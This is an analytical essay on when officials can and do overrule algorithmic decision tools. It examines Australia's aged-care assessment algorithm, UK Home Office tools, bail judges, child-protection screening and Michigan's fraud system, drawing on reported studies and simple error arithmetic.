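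Unlike those in the model, real officials do not work out thresholds, and some will overrule an output on principle, whatever the consequences for them. The model also assumes the official already knows *p*, when finding it out may take most of a day.

### Why overrides can run one way

The penalty for a mistaken override often depends on its direction. One example is the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, the second tool in Privacy International's complaint. According to Computer Weekly, it uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag. Every three months it recommends either keeping the tag on or moving the person to a device that is not fitted to the body and requires biometric checks several times a day. The Home Office used the tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

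An official who thinks a man's score is too high may take him off the tag. If he then disappears, the Home Office will know that he is missing and that she went against the recommendation. If she instead leaves a harmless man on the tag for another three months, nobody will find out that he would have stayed anyway, because his good behaviour will look like proof that the tag worked.

If she thinks a score is too low and keeps a man electronically tagged against the recommendation, she runs much less risk. He may complain, but he can hardly prove what he would have done without the tag.

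Suppose that, in the model, the official faces a penalty of 3 for mistakenly lowering a risk score and none for mistakenly raising one. If she follows a score that is too high, she faces no penalty. If she follows one that is too low, the penalty is 0.5, because something bad happens but she can blame the tool. With *c* at 0.5, she needs to be 90% sure before she lowers a score and only 60% sure before she raises one. If she reviews 100 scores that she is 75% sure are too high and another 100 that she is 75% sure are too low, she will lower none of the first group and raise all of the second. Her review would therefore make the outcome harsher even if the software erred equally in both directions.

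No published figures here show whether officials who review ankle tags behave like this. The senior hotline workers who sent more families for investigation may have feared missing a dangerous case, but old habit would explain it just as well.

Which decision is safer for the official depends on which mistakes become public, so it is not always the harsher one. A benefits agency that reports how much it lost to overpayments will make staff nervous about clearing a fraud flag. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though, officials there had reason to worry about wrongly accusing someone. In the model, such a scandal raises *b_f*. Limited resources also restrict harshness, because if a caseworker marks every family as high risk, there will soon be too few colleagues to visit them all.

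An agency can at least count upward and downward overrides separately. If nine out of ten raise the assessed risk, the tool may be too lenient or the staff may be protecting themselves, and the agency would need to look at the outcomes to tell which.

### Fear or trust?

An official who confirms a wrong output may be afraid to overrule it, or she may believe it is right. In the model, fear raises the threshold for overruling and trust lowers *p*, but she confirms the output in either case.

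The Avola study contains both explanations. The legal adviser suspected that reports and quality checks discourage caseworkers from overruling the tool. In their own analysis, de Troya and colleagues describe a caseworker who trusts it too much. They used a safety engineering method, developed for fields such as aviation, in which analysts list the losses to avoid, map who controls what, and work out how a control could fail. In their scenario, a person's record is out of date, so Avola recommends refusing a benefit he is entitled to. The caseworker approves the refusal because she thinks of Avola as software that just applies the law. Analysts can use this method to find ways review could fail, but not to measure how often each one happens.

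The clearest evidence that trust does not fully explain why officials defer to a system comes from Poland, where a third of the officials surveyed said they usually or always left a profile in place when they thought it was wrong. The Dutch experiments with invented teachers cannot show how much the burden of overruling matters, because participants did not have to write a justification or look for the contrary evidence, which was already in front of them.

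There is also evidence that officials trust these systems, since Polish counsellors seem to have doubted only a small share of profiles. Such trust can be reasonable. If Avola's rules are correct and the records are up to date, a caseworker who believes its output will nearly always be right.

The Home Office could fairly easily test whether having to write an explanation deters caseworkers from rejecting IPIC's recommendations. For a month, it could drop the requirement for half of them, chosen at random. If that group rejected 8% of recommendations and the others 3%, the requirement was deterring rejections. If the rates were the same, rejections would be rare for some other reason, perhaps because caseworkers trust the system or because its recommendations are mostly right. A higher rate would not prove that decisions had improved, since some caseworkers might reject recommendations carelessly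 if they didn't have to explain why. To check, experienced staff would have to decide a sample of the cases again.

Fear and trust may also be harder to separate than a survey suggests. Checking an output takes time and is worthwhile only if the result might change the decision. An official whose threshold is close to 100% will almost always confirm the output whatever she finds, so she has little reason to check it. If she doesn't check, she will rarely find anything wrong, and she can honestly tell a researcher that she seldom has doubts. The small number of doubts in Poland may therefore be partly a result of the consequences officials faced for acting on them.

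The same could happen with IPIC. Privacy International writes that thousands of people have already appeared with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A caseworker who carefully compares a recommendation with the other records might catch some of these errors. But if she expects to accept the recommendation anyway, she may open Atlas only because the manual requires it and read little of it.

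## When officials have no power to overrule: Australia's aged-care assessments

Unlike Home Office caseworkers, who can reject a recommendation if they explain why, Australian aged-care assessors cannot overrule the software that sets how much help an older person will receive at home. Since 1 November 2025 that amount has been binding, even when an assessor is certain it is wrong.

The Support at Home programme subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that older people can stay in their homes. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that at 30 June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and more than 106,000 were waiting for the level of help the government had approved for them.

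### From an interview to a sum of money

Australia's aged-care assessors work for organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year government contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and asks about health, mobility and living circumstances, as Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire.

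The IAT includes 11 validated instruments, standard tests that researchers have checked against the condition they are meant to measure. In a 2023 trial, these included scales for depression and incontinence and an index of mobility. The assessor uses only those relevant to the person's condition.

An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law, describes its three layers:

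1. what the person can physically and mentally do;
2. how well the person's needs are already met, for example by a husband who cooks;
3. "compounding factors" that make this person's care more complex than that of others with the same abilities and the same help.

The third layer consists of regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. Funding has eight levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts annual funding at A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. A mistake of one level changes funding by between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on which two levels are involved.

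A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. By June 2026, everyone classed as urgent was getting funding within a month, while medium-priority applicants waited five to six months and standard-priority applicants seven to eight (Aged Care Insite, *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*, 2026). Someone wrongly classed as standard rather than urgent can therefore lose half a year of care even if their funding level is right. When demand is high, the department can reduce this loss by allocating interim places, which carry 60% of the full funding (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Aged care legislation summary of amendments*, 2025).

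| Stage | What controls the result |
|---|---|
| Interview, choice of instruments, answers | The assessor's judgment |
| Funding level | First algorithm |
| Priority | Second algorithm |
| Formal decision | An official called an assessment delegate, who has to adopt the algorithm's level |
| Support plan | The assessor and the older person, within the funding level |

The delegate legally makes the decision but cannot change the level she approves. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes the IAT itself as a system designed to make decisions, which is closer to what happens than the legal description.

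### How the override disappeared

The tool began with a royal commission's 2021 recommendation to replace the existing assessment processes with a single one. In April 2023 the department launched a three-month trial in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. It then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

The released papers include a review by Taylor Fry, written when the department planned to let further testing determine whether a person would keep final responsibility for funding decisions. The reviewers called it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it directly affect funding. They said their opinion took into account that a human decision-maker might be kept, and that examining whether the system would perform well enough to remove one was outside their scope.

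They also found that assessors had used the depression scale and both incontinence scales with fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people each, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors very rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to change the algorithm, and these may have filled some of these gaps in the data.

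According to Liao, assessors were promised an override in early guidance. In October 2025, officials discussed the override in emails that the department has partly redacted. On 31 October, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department issued a revised assessment manual. In an accompanying email, it told assessors not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home-support level, for example from 3 to 4.

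The department prepared talking points for telephone calls to the assessment organisations. It expected to be asked, among other things, how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right, now that assessors were losing the ability to exercise clinical judgment. Its suggested answer was that assessors would still use that judgment when they completed the tool.

The software kept its override function because assessors could still use it to recommend a nursing home or short-term care, such as end-of-life support. Anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with the assessment organisations, although it promised to be supportive while people adjusted. An organisation that depends on one of those contracts has a reason to discourage its staff from using the function for anything other than those two recommendations.

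The remaining exceptions could work against the programme's purpose. An assessor who thinks that level 3 is too low for a widow living alone can't move her to level 4, but can override the output to recommend a nursing home. There is no evidence that assessors recommend nursing homes for this reason, but the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among the settings that too often speed up people's decline.

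### Was the override ever lawful?

The department says it had no choice because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets fixed criteria for each level, so a delegate cannot approve a different level. Senator Paul Scarr, who sat on the committee that examined the rules, objected in a speech on 11 March 2026. He pointed out that section 81-10 does not mention overriding and that nobody had told the committee that guidelines would forbid it (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*).

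The department is probably right about the legal effect. If the Act requires an official to classify people by listed criteria, she breaks the law by using others, even if the rule doesn't contain the word "override". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also concluded that assessors have no authority to replace the result. Scarr's complaint about Parliament is stronger, since a senator could have read the section closely without realising it would end clinical discretion.

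The rules set out the criteria in the first two layers but omitted the regression equations in the third. The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, so for eleven months delegates had to follow a formula that was only partly set out in the rules.

In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. A year later the Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box". The formula may well be simple enough for a statistician to check, but no one outside the department could do so while the equations were unpublished.

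### The case for giving everyone the same formula

The government's main reason for binding assessors is fairness. Many organisations carry out assessments, and some assessors may be more generous than others. The department argues that an algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. It also argues that standard rules are needed to share limited aged-care funding equitably. Limiting overrides can be reasonable, since officials sometimes make decisions worse when they depart from a system.

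But the algorithm guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same level. Two assessors might visit the same man on different days. One sees him get out of a chair slowly and records that he can manage alone, while the other records that he needs help. The formula may give him two different levels, although his needs have not changed. Consistent funding therefore depends on skilled assessors. The Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all of them held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

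A consistent formula can also be wrong in the same way for everybody. The article in the Hindustan Times describes a better way to build one by assessing many people, recording the care they receive, and checking whether people at each level of need do well on it. The article reports finding no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support people would need, using only those people's answers. The average of many experts' estimates may be more reliable than one assessor's opinion, but the assessor, unlike the experts, has met the person.

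According to the same article, each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. This calculation does not show how often the funding level is wrong, because few people need all 11 instruments and one wrong score may leave the level unchanged.

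Motor neurone disease is a clearer example of what the formula can miss. Someone who can still walk at the assessment may be unable to a few months later, while another person with the same answers stays stable for years. According to Liao, the tool repeatedly failed to identify such cases as urgent, and on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. The pathway does not help people with other illnesses that advance just as fast. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

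The department also said that assessors could not override the algorithm for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, but that they should consider culturally appropriate instruments. One such instrument, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was among the tests that assessors seldom used in the first half of the trial.

### What would overrides cost?

In July 2026 Labor senator Anita Green argued that a broad power to override would risk undermining fairness and slowing access. She has a point about the queue, because moving one person from standard to urgent may make others, whom the assessor never meets, wait longer.

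The effect on spending is easier to estimate. The gap between neighbouring levels averages about A$9,600 a year. If assessors raised one in ten of the 390,000 people on packages by one level, the extra cost would be about A$375 million a year. This assumes they raised people evenly across the levels, and it ignores what people pay towards their own care. The money would pay for care those people need if the assessors were right, but it would come at the expense of others if the assessors were merely generous.

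One MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, nearly four times that amount. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said this was because providers had limited capacity. If he is right, the government could afford some overrides, but people with higher levels would still compete with others for care workers.

### What 606 reviews can show

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the 989 arrived over about seven months, the monthly rate rose tenfold. But the programme and the law changed at the same time, and the tool was in the news, so some of the increase may come from people who would previously have accepted a result they disliked.

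By early June the department had finalised 606 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |

Of the 224 requests that ended with a decision to affirm or change the result, 132 (59%) led to a change. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, so 59% should not be read as the algorithm's overall error rate. If 100,000 people had received a classification in those months, the 132 changes would be 0.13% of them. If everyone else's classification were wrong as often as those in the decided reviews, about 59,000 people would have the wrong level. The review figures alone cannot show where the true number lies between 132 and 59,000.

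Some errors never reach a review, partly because hardly anyone complains about receiving too much. A very frail person without relatives may not manage to write a letter within 28 days, and people often don't know how their answers led to their level. The 215 who withdrew may have given up, or solved the problem another way.

The reviewer's decision is also an unreliable test of the algorithm. She may change a level because of new medical evidence that the assessor never had. She probably also has to apply the same criteria as the delegate. If so, she can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but has to affirm a level that was correctly calculated from a bad formula.

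Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). These examples suggest that the errors are more than isolated accidents, but the group has an interest in higher funding and did not choose them at random.

### The Ombudsman's findings

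The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in a 104-page report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* nevertheless attributes to him the view that many outcomes were inappropriate. His reported view is good reason to believe that the complaints had substance, but it does not show how often the results were wrong.

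Anderson's findings about the department's preparation are better supported. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments. He replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps to explain why a Senate hearing was told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction, while the department kept referring to 22,000 trials. Assessors had tested the questions in 2023, but in a system where a person might still have made the final decision.

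Anderson also found that the department had not carried out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, on explaining automated decisions to the public and on having a body audit them. He said the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

He made ten recommendations. The most important for assessors was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower alternative it was already planning.

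### A veto in Parliament, a referral in practice

In June 2026, the government was still excluding human oversight from its "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). Three weeks later, on 2 July, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens sponsored it with the opposition Coalition and an independent senator. Rae, whose party opposed the bill, promised a different solution (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026).

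The bill would allow a qualified assessor to change a result on clinical grounds, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment. Aged Care Insite describes the override as being for cases where the tool has rated someone's needs or priority too low. If that is right, assessors could raise results but not lower them, and average funding would rise unless the department made the formula stricter for everyone else.

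In August, Labor used its majority in the House of Representatives to shut down debate on the bill. A Senate committee has also examined the programme and made 19 recommendations in its interim report, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment.

Under the government's plan, officials would instead refer unusual cases to the System Governor (the head of the department), who could change the result in exceptional circumstances. The government expects this to start in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to be published in the first half of 2027.

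A referral route leaves exceptions to a small group, whose decisions should be more consistent than those of thousands of assessors. But the person deciding will not have met the applicant, and the group may receive more cases than it can handle promptly. If assessors complete 200,000 assessments a year and delegates refer 1% of them, the System Governor's staff will receive 2,000 cases, or eight a day over 250 working days. If delegates refer 5%, the staff will receive 40 a day. Anderson doubted that the referral route would be enough.

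### Changing the answers instead

When officials can overrule a system but doing so is slow or risky for them, an agency can encourage it by shortening the form or reassuring staff that they won't be punished. These measures don't help an assessor who has no power to overrule. Even if she has conclusive evidence and a sympathetic manager, the funding level stays the same unless the assessment answers change.

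An assessor who ticked that a woman could shower alone, and then learned from the woman's daughter that she could not, should correct the record. Delegates who find an error have 42 days after a decision to request a correction. An assessor may also be tempted to change an accurate answer, recording a little more confusion or a worse fall, because she thinks the resulting level is too low. Polish counsellors could steer a profile in the same way. There are no public figures on how often Australian assessors change accurate answers.

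Such an assessor may get the right funding for the person in front of her but harm others. The department will see that she accepted the output, with no sign that she disagreed. It plans to use the results to refine the algorithm, so false answers could also distort later versions. Suppose assessors record 300 people as needing help to shower when they don't. Someone who compares the records with the care people use may conclude that this help takes less time than it does, and reduce its weight in the formula. People who do need the help, and whose assessors answered accurately, would then receive too little funding.

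Publishing the equations, as transparency requires, may make it easier for assessors to alter answers, because they can work out which answer will raise the level. An official override with a written reason would at least leave the answers unaltered and show the department where clinicians disagreed with the formula.

If the assessor leaves an accurate answer alone, the older person has to get a wrong level corrected. They must suspect that the level is wrong, ask for a review in time and win it. If one in ten people with a wrong level asked for a review, and 59% of them succeeded, only about 6% of the errors would be corrected. The assessor already knows the case and how the tool works, but the task falls to someone who has just asked the government for help with daily life.

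Her daughter, if registered as a supporter, can request the review for her. The request has a reasonable chance of success if the daughter can show that the assessor recorded something wrongly. If every answer was right and the formula still gave her mother too little, the daughter may have nothing to correct and can only hope that the case is accepted as exceptional under the new route.

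## Whether overruling makes decisions better

Australia's aged-care department stopped assessors from changing funding levels partly because some assessors might be more generous than others. That could be a sound reason, because the power to overrule a system improves decisions only if officials use it mainly when the system's output is wrong.

This is harder than it sounds. In the earlier notation, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and officials overrule a share *d* of the wrong outputs and *f* of the right ones. For a yes-or-no decision, overruling reduces the number of errors only if officials correct more outputs than they spoil:

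*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*, or *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

When 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, overruling reduces errors only if officials are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. Suppose they overrule 30% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, they correct 30 errors and create 45. They are six times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one, so they can tell the two apart to some extent, but the agency would make fewer mistakes if they never overruled anything. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, the required ratio rises to 49.

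The calculation counts every error equally, which may be unfair to the officials. If the outputs are fraud flags, an agency might consider a false accusation five times as bad as a missed fraud. The 30 corrected accusations then outweigh the 45 missed frauds, and the required ratio falls from 9 to 1.8.

### The case for making overrides hard

An official may weigh the same facts differently when she is tired or has just had a bad case. She may also follow the system's output only when it fits a stereotype. An agency that makes overrides difficult will lose some good corrections, but it may prevent more bad ones.

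*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites evidence from other fields that overruling can make decisions worse. In one study, hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another, most of doctors' departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by differences in how patients responded to treatment. A third study points the other way. It found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

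Their own study covers bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States from October 2016 to March 2020. It includes 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who decided whether defendants could go home before trial. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing a court date and being arrested again. It recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

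A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who designed it. To avoid treating that as a mistake, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released. They subtracted the algorithm's misconduct rate from hers, where misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A positive difference meant she had chosen worse than the algorithm.

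### Outcomes that nobody sees

The comparison is difficult, like almost every attempt to judge overrides, because researchers can't see what would have happened under a different decision. If a judge releases a man against the algorithm's advice, researchers can see what he does next, but if she detains a man the algorithm would have released, they can't see whether he would have come to court. The same problem arises when child-protection workers decide not to visit a family, or when an employment office doesn't send a job seeker on a course.

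Researchers learn almost nothing by guessing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if all of those defendants would have behaved well, but zero if all of them would have missed court or reoffended.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota. Defendants faced whichever judge was working that shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everybody, and the defendants they released give a good idea of how those whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants she released, then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that if judges released everyone, 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct. They repeated this for defendants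 below each score cutoff to work out how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release rate.

The method relies on the line being reasonably accurate for the last few per cent of defendants. A more flexible curve gave 13.5% instead of 14.7%, but the comparison between the judges and the algorithm was much the same.

### Most judges did worse

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. That is about 24 more people missing court or getting arrested for every 1,000 released. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 with the same 90% figure.

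They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

The estimate for releasing everyone also suggests that the judges chose badly, detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, the rate among those detained would have been only about 9%. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true figure were 15.9%, the two groups would have been equally risky.

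Not all of these were simple errors of prediction. Judges could set a sum of money as bail, and the researchers counted a defendant who did not pay as detained. A harmless man without savings could therefore stay in jail even though the judge had expected him to pay and leave. Her decision would still have been poor, since her report did not show what he could afford, but she would have misjudged his finances.

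The judges also treated similar defendants very differently. Their release rates, adjusted for the shifts they worked, ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the share of defendants in unrelated cases who got out fell by 5.4 percentage points over her next four shifts. The share fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by 0.7 points for white defendants, though the smaller drop could be due to chance.

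This is strong evidence for limiting discretion in that court, but pressure to follow an algorithm may not improve decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the election. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the election.

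Judges may also agree with a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, which fits the earlier argument that an official can use one as an excuse. A rule that discourages overrides would add to the pressure to agree, whether or not the recommendation was right.

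### Why a benefits office is different

Bail judges in this city had a single legal aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low, and the algorithm predicted misconduct. An official who decides whether a family needs a visit or a person qualifies for a benefit has to consider more than a single forecast, so overruling the score may be correct even when the forecast is good. In Pokharel and colleagues' model of homeless services, the standard rule gives housing to the household in greatest need, but a caseworker may depart from it to help a household that would gain more. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the aim is to put need first or to keep the most people housed.

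The judges also knew very little about each defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or his lawyer. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. A benefit officer, by contrast, can seek more information by telephoning an employer or writing to an aunt.

Most importantly, bail decisions depend on predictions, while many administrative decisions depend on facts that already exist. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish between diagnosis, where somebody could in principle find out the truth, and prediction, where even a perfect method will sometimes be wrong. They note that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis. Research on prediction has more often found *algorithm aversion*, a tendency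 to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Whether a man borrowed $1,200 from his aunt is a matter of diagnosis. An official can investigate it, and an auditor can later check her answer without guessing what would have happened under a different decision.

Child-protection screening is closer to bail in that it involves a prediction, but the officials have more to go on.

### When the score was wrong in Allegheny County

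In August 2016, Allegheny County's hotline workers began using a family screening score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. One part of the tool predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home. If that prediction was 18 or higher for any child in a report, the screen marked the report for "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

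The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes", so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or very close, but some differed enough to change whether the "mandatory" label appeared.

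This was a rare chance to see what officials do when a real system makes mistakes and nobody has warned them. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they hadn't simply ignored it.

The workers had heard or read what the caller said, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If the faulty query counted a family's three previous reports as none, a worker who opened the file could see them and would have reason to doubt a low score.

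The study does not show that the workers protected more children. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data, so a worker who departed from a miscalculated score may have moved closer to the corrected one and still been wrong about the family. Some changes in the recalculation did not correct faults, since a different adult might turn out to be the suspected abuser as a case developed. Most of the errors were also small, so the workers' success with them does not show how they would have coped with a system that was badly wrong most of the time.

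De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked whether racial or economic disparities in screening decisions changed after workers began using the tool. They found no significant change, so letting workers depart from the score did not make disparities noticeably worse than they were before the tool.

The same paper describes a less reassuring study of judges in Maryland, where people had made errors in calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences.

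### Giving a score to some teams and not others

The field experiment in *Better Together?* provides better evidence on whether children benefit. It took place in a different county and used hospital records from Colorado. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed newly reported families and sent an investigator to about 30% of them. The teams could consult a score predicting whether a child would go into foster care within two years, but only for a randomly chosen set of families. The teams always made the final decision.

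Children in families for which a score was available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the comparison group. An earlier version of *Better Together?* reported a 29% reduction, so the estimate depends on the analysis. The researchers chose hospital records partly because they capture serious harm whether or not anyone investigated the family. This avoids much of the problem of unseen outcomes, but it misses neglect and abuse that never lead to a hospital visit.

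The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. They sent more investigators to children who later turned out to be in danger and fewer to children in better health. Their notes suggest this was because the score summarised a family's history, so the teams talked more about things it did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. They may also have considered whether a visit would help. Another visit may achieve little if a family's score is high because of events that investigators have already dealt with several times.

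The experiment does not directly measure the value of overruling, because the researchers randomized access to the score, not the power to overrule it. To measure that value directly, they would have needed a third group of families for whom the score alone decided. That was legally and practically impossible, so they used the data they had to estimate how the score alone would have done. In these estimates, teams with the score probably did better than the score alone, and forcing them to investigate every family above a cutoff would not have helped. The estimates depend on assumptions about families whom nobody investigated, so they are weaker evidence than the fall in injuries.

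The results on race are also tentative, partly because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Teams with access to the score investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than teams without it, at a rate close to that for other low-scoring children. There was no detectable increase in harm. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but none of these changes was statistically significant by the usual standard.

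In a randomized evaluation in Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors could see a risk score. Unlike the teams in *Better Together?*, these supervisors placed more of the highest-scoring children in foster care, so reports may have fallen partly because those children no longer lived with the parents whom neighbours and teachers had been reporting. Even so, officials in both counties kept their discretion, and children seem to have done better once a score was available.

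### Michigan's fraud accusations

None of these studies concerns a system that was wrong on a huge scale. According to Dedyaev's *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), Michigan's MiDAS, which looked for fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Reversing the system took nine years and a $20 million settlement, although the state had turned it on with one administrative decision.

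With so many errors to find, even a fairly careless reviewer could have helped. If 60% of accusations are wrong, the ratio in the formula is 0.67, so an official who overruled at random would overturn more wrong accusations than correct ones. Dedyaev argues that the decisive question in such systems is who suffers the consequences of a mistake. In Michigan the accused person did, which is a further reason to give more weight to wrong accusations than to missed frauds.

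Comparing the error rate of accusations that a system made alone with that of accusations that staff helped make would not by itself show whether staff involvement helped. Nobody assigns the cases at random, so a difference could come from the kind of case in each group.

Here is an invented example in which staff make no difference at all. Accusations backed by an employer's pay records are wrong 20% of the time, and those without such records 70% of the time, whoever handles them. The agency sends staff mostly the cases with records:

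| | Cases with pay records | Cases without pay records | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff took part | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| System alone | 20% | 80% | 60% |

If an agency sends staff the easier cases, their involvement can appear to halve the error rate even when it has no effect. If it sends them the hardest cases, they can look worse than the system even when they correct many of its mistakes. "Staff took part" can also mean anything from an hour of checking to a click. A fair test would randomly assign comparable cases to staff review or to the system alone, and have someone else establish the facts in all of them.

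### What the better judges used

The officials in Allegheny County and in *Better Together?* knew things that the score did not take into account, while the bail judges had little more than a short report. This suggests that overruling helps when an official has relevant information the system lacks. Some of the bail judges did beat the algorithm, so the bail study is useful for examining this idea further.

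Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. For each group, they trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions using only the facts the algorithm used, leaving out anything else the judges knew. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

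So neither group gained anything by weighing the facts the algorithm used differently from the way it did. The two groups differed in how they used the rest of the report. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warning signs that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. They also set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. After hearing about an unrelated defendant's violent crime, only the weaker judges became stricter.

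The survey is small, and the researchers describe this evidence as suggestive. It also shows that extra information isn't enough to improve decisions. Both groups received the same reports, and the weaker judges would have made better decisions if they had ignored the information the algorithm didn't use. Angelova and colleagues mention a similar result for radiologists. Receiving an algorithm's predictions improved their accuracy on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

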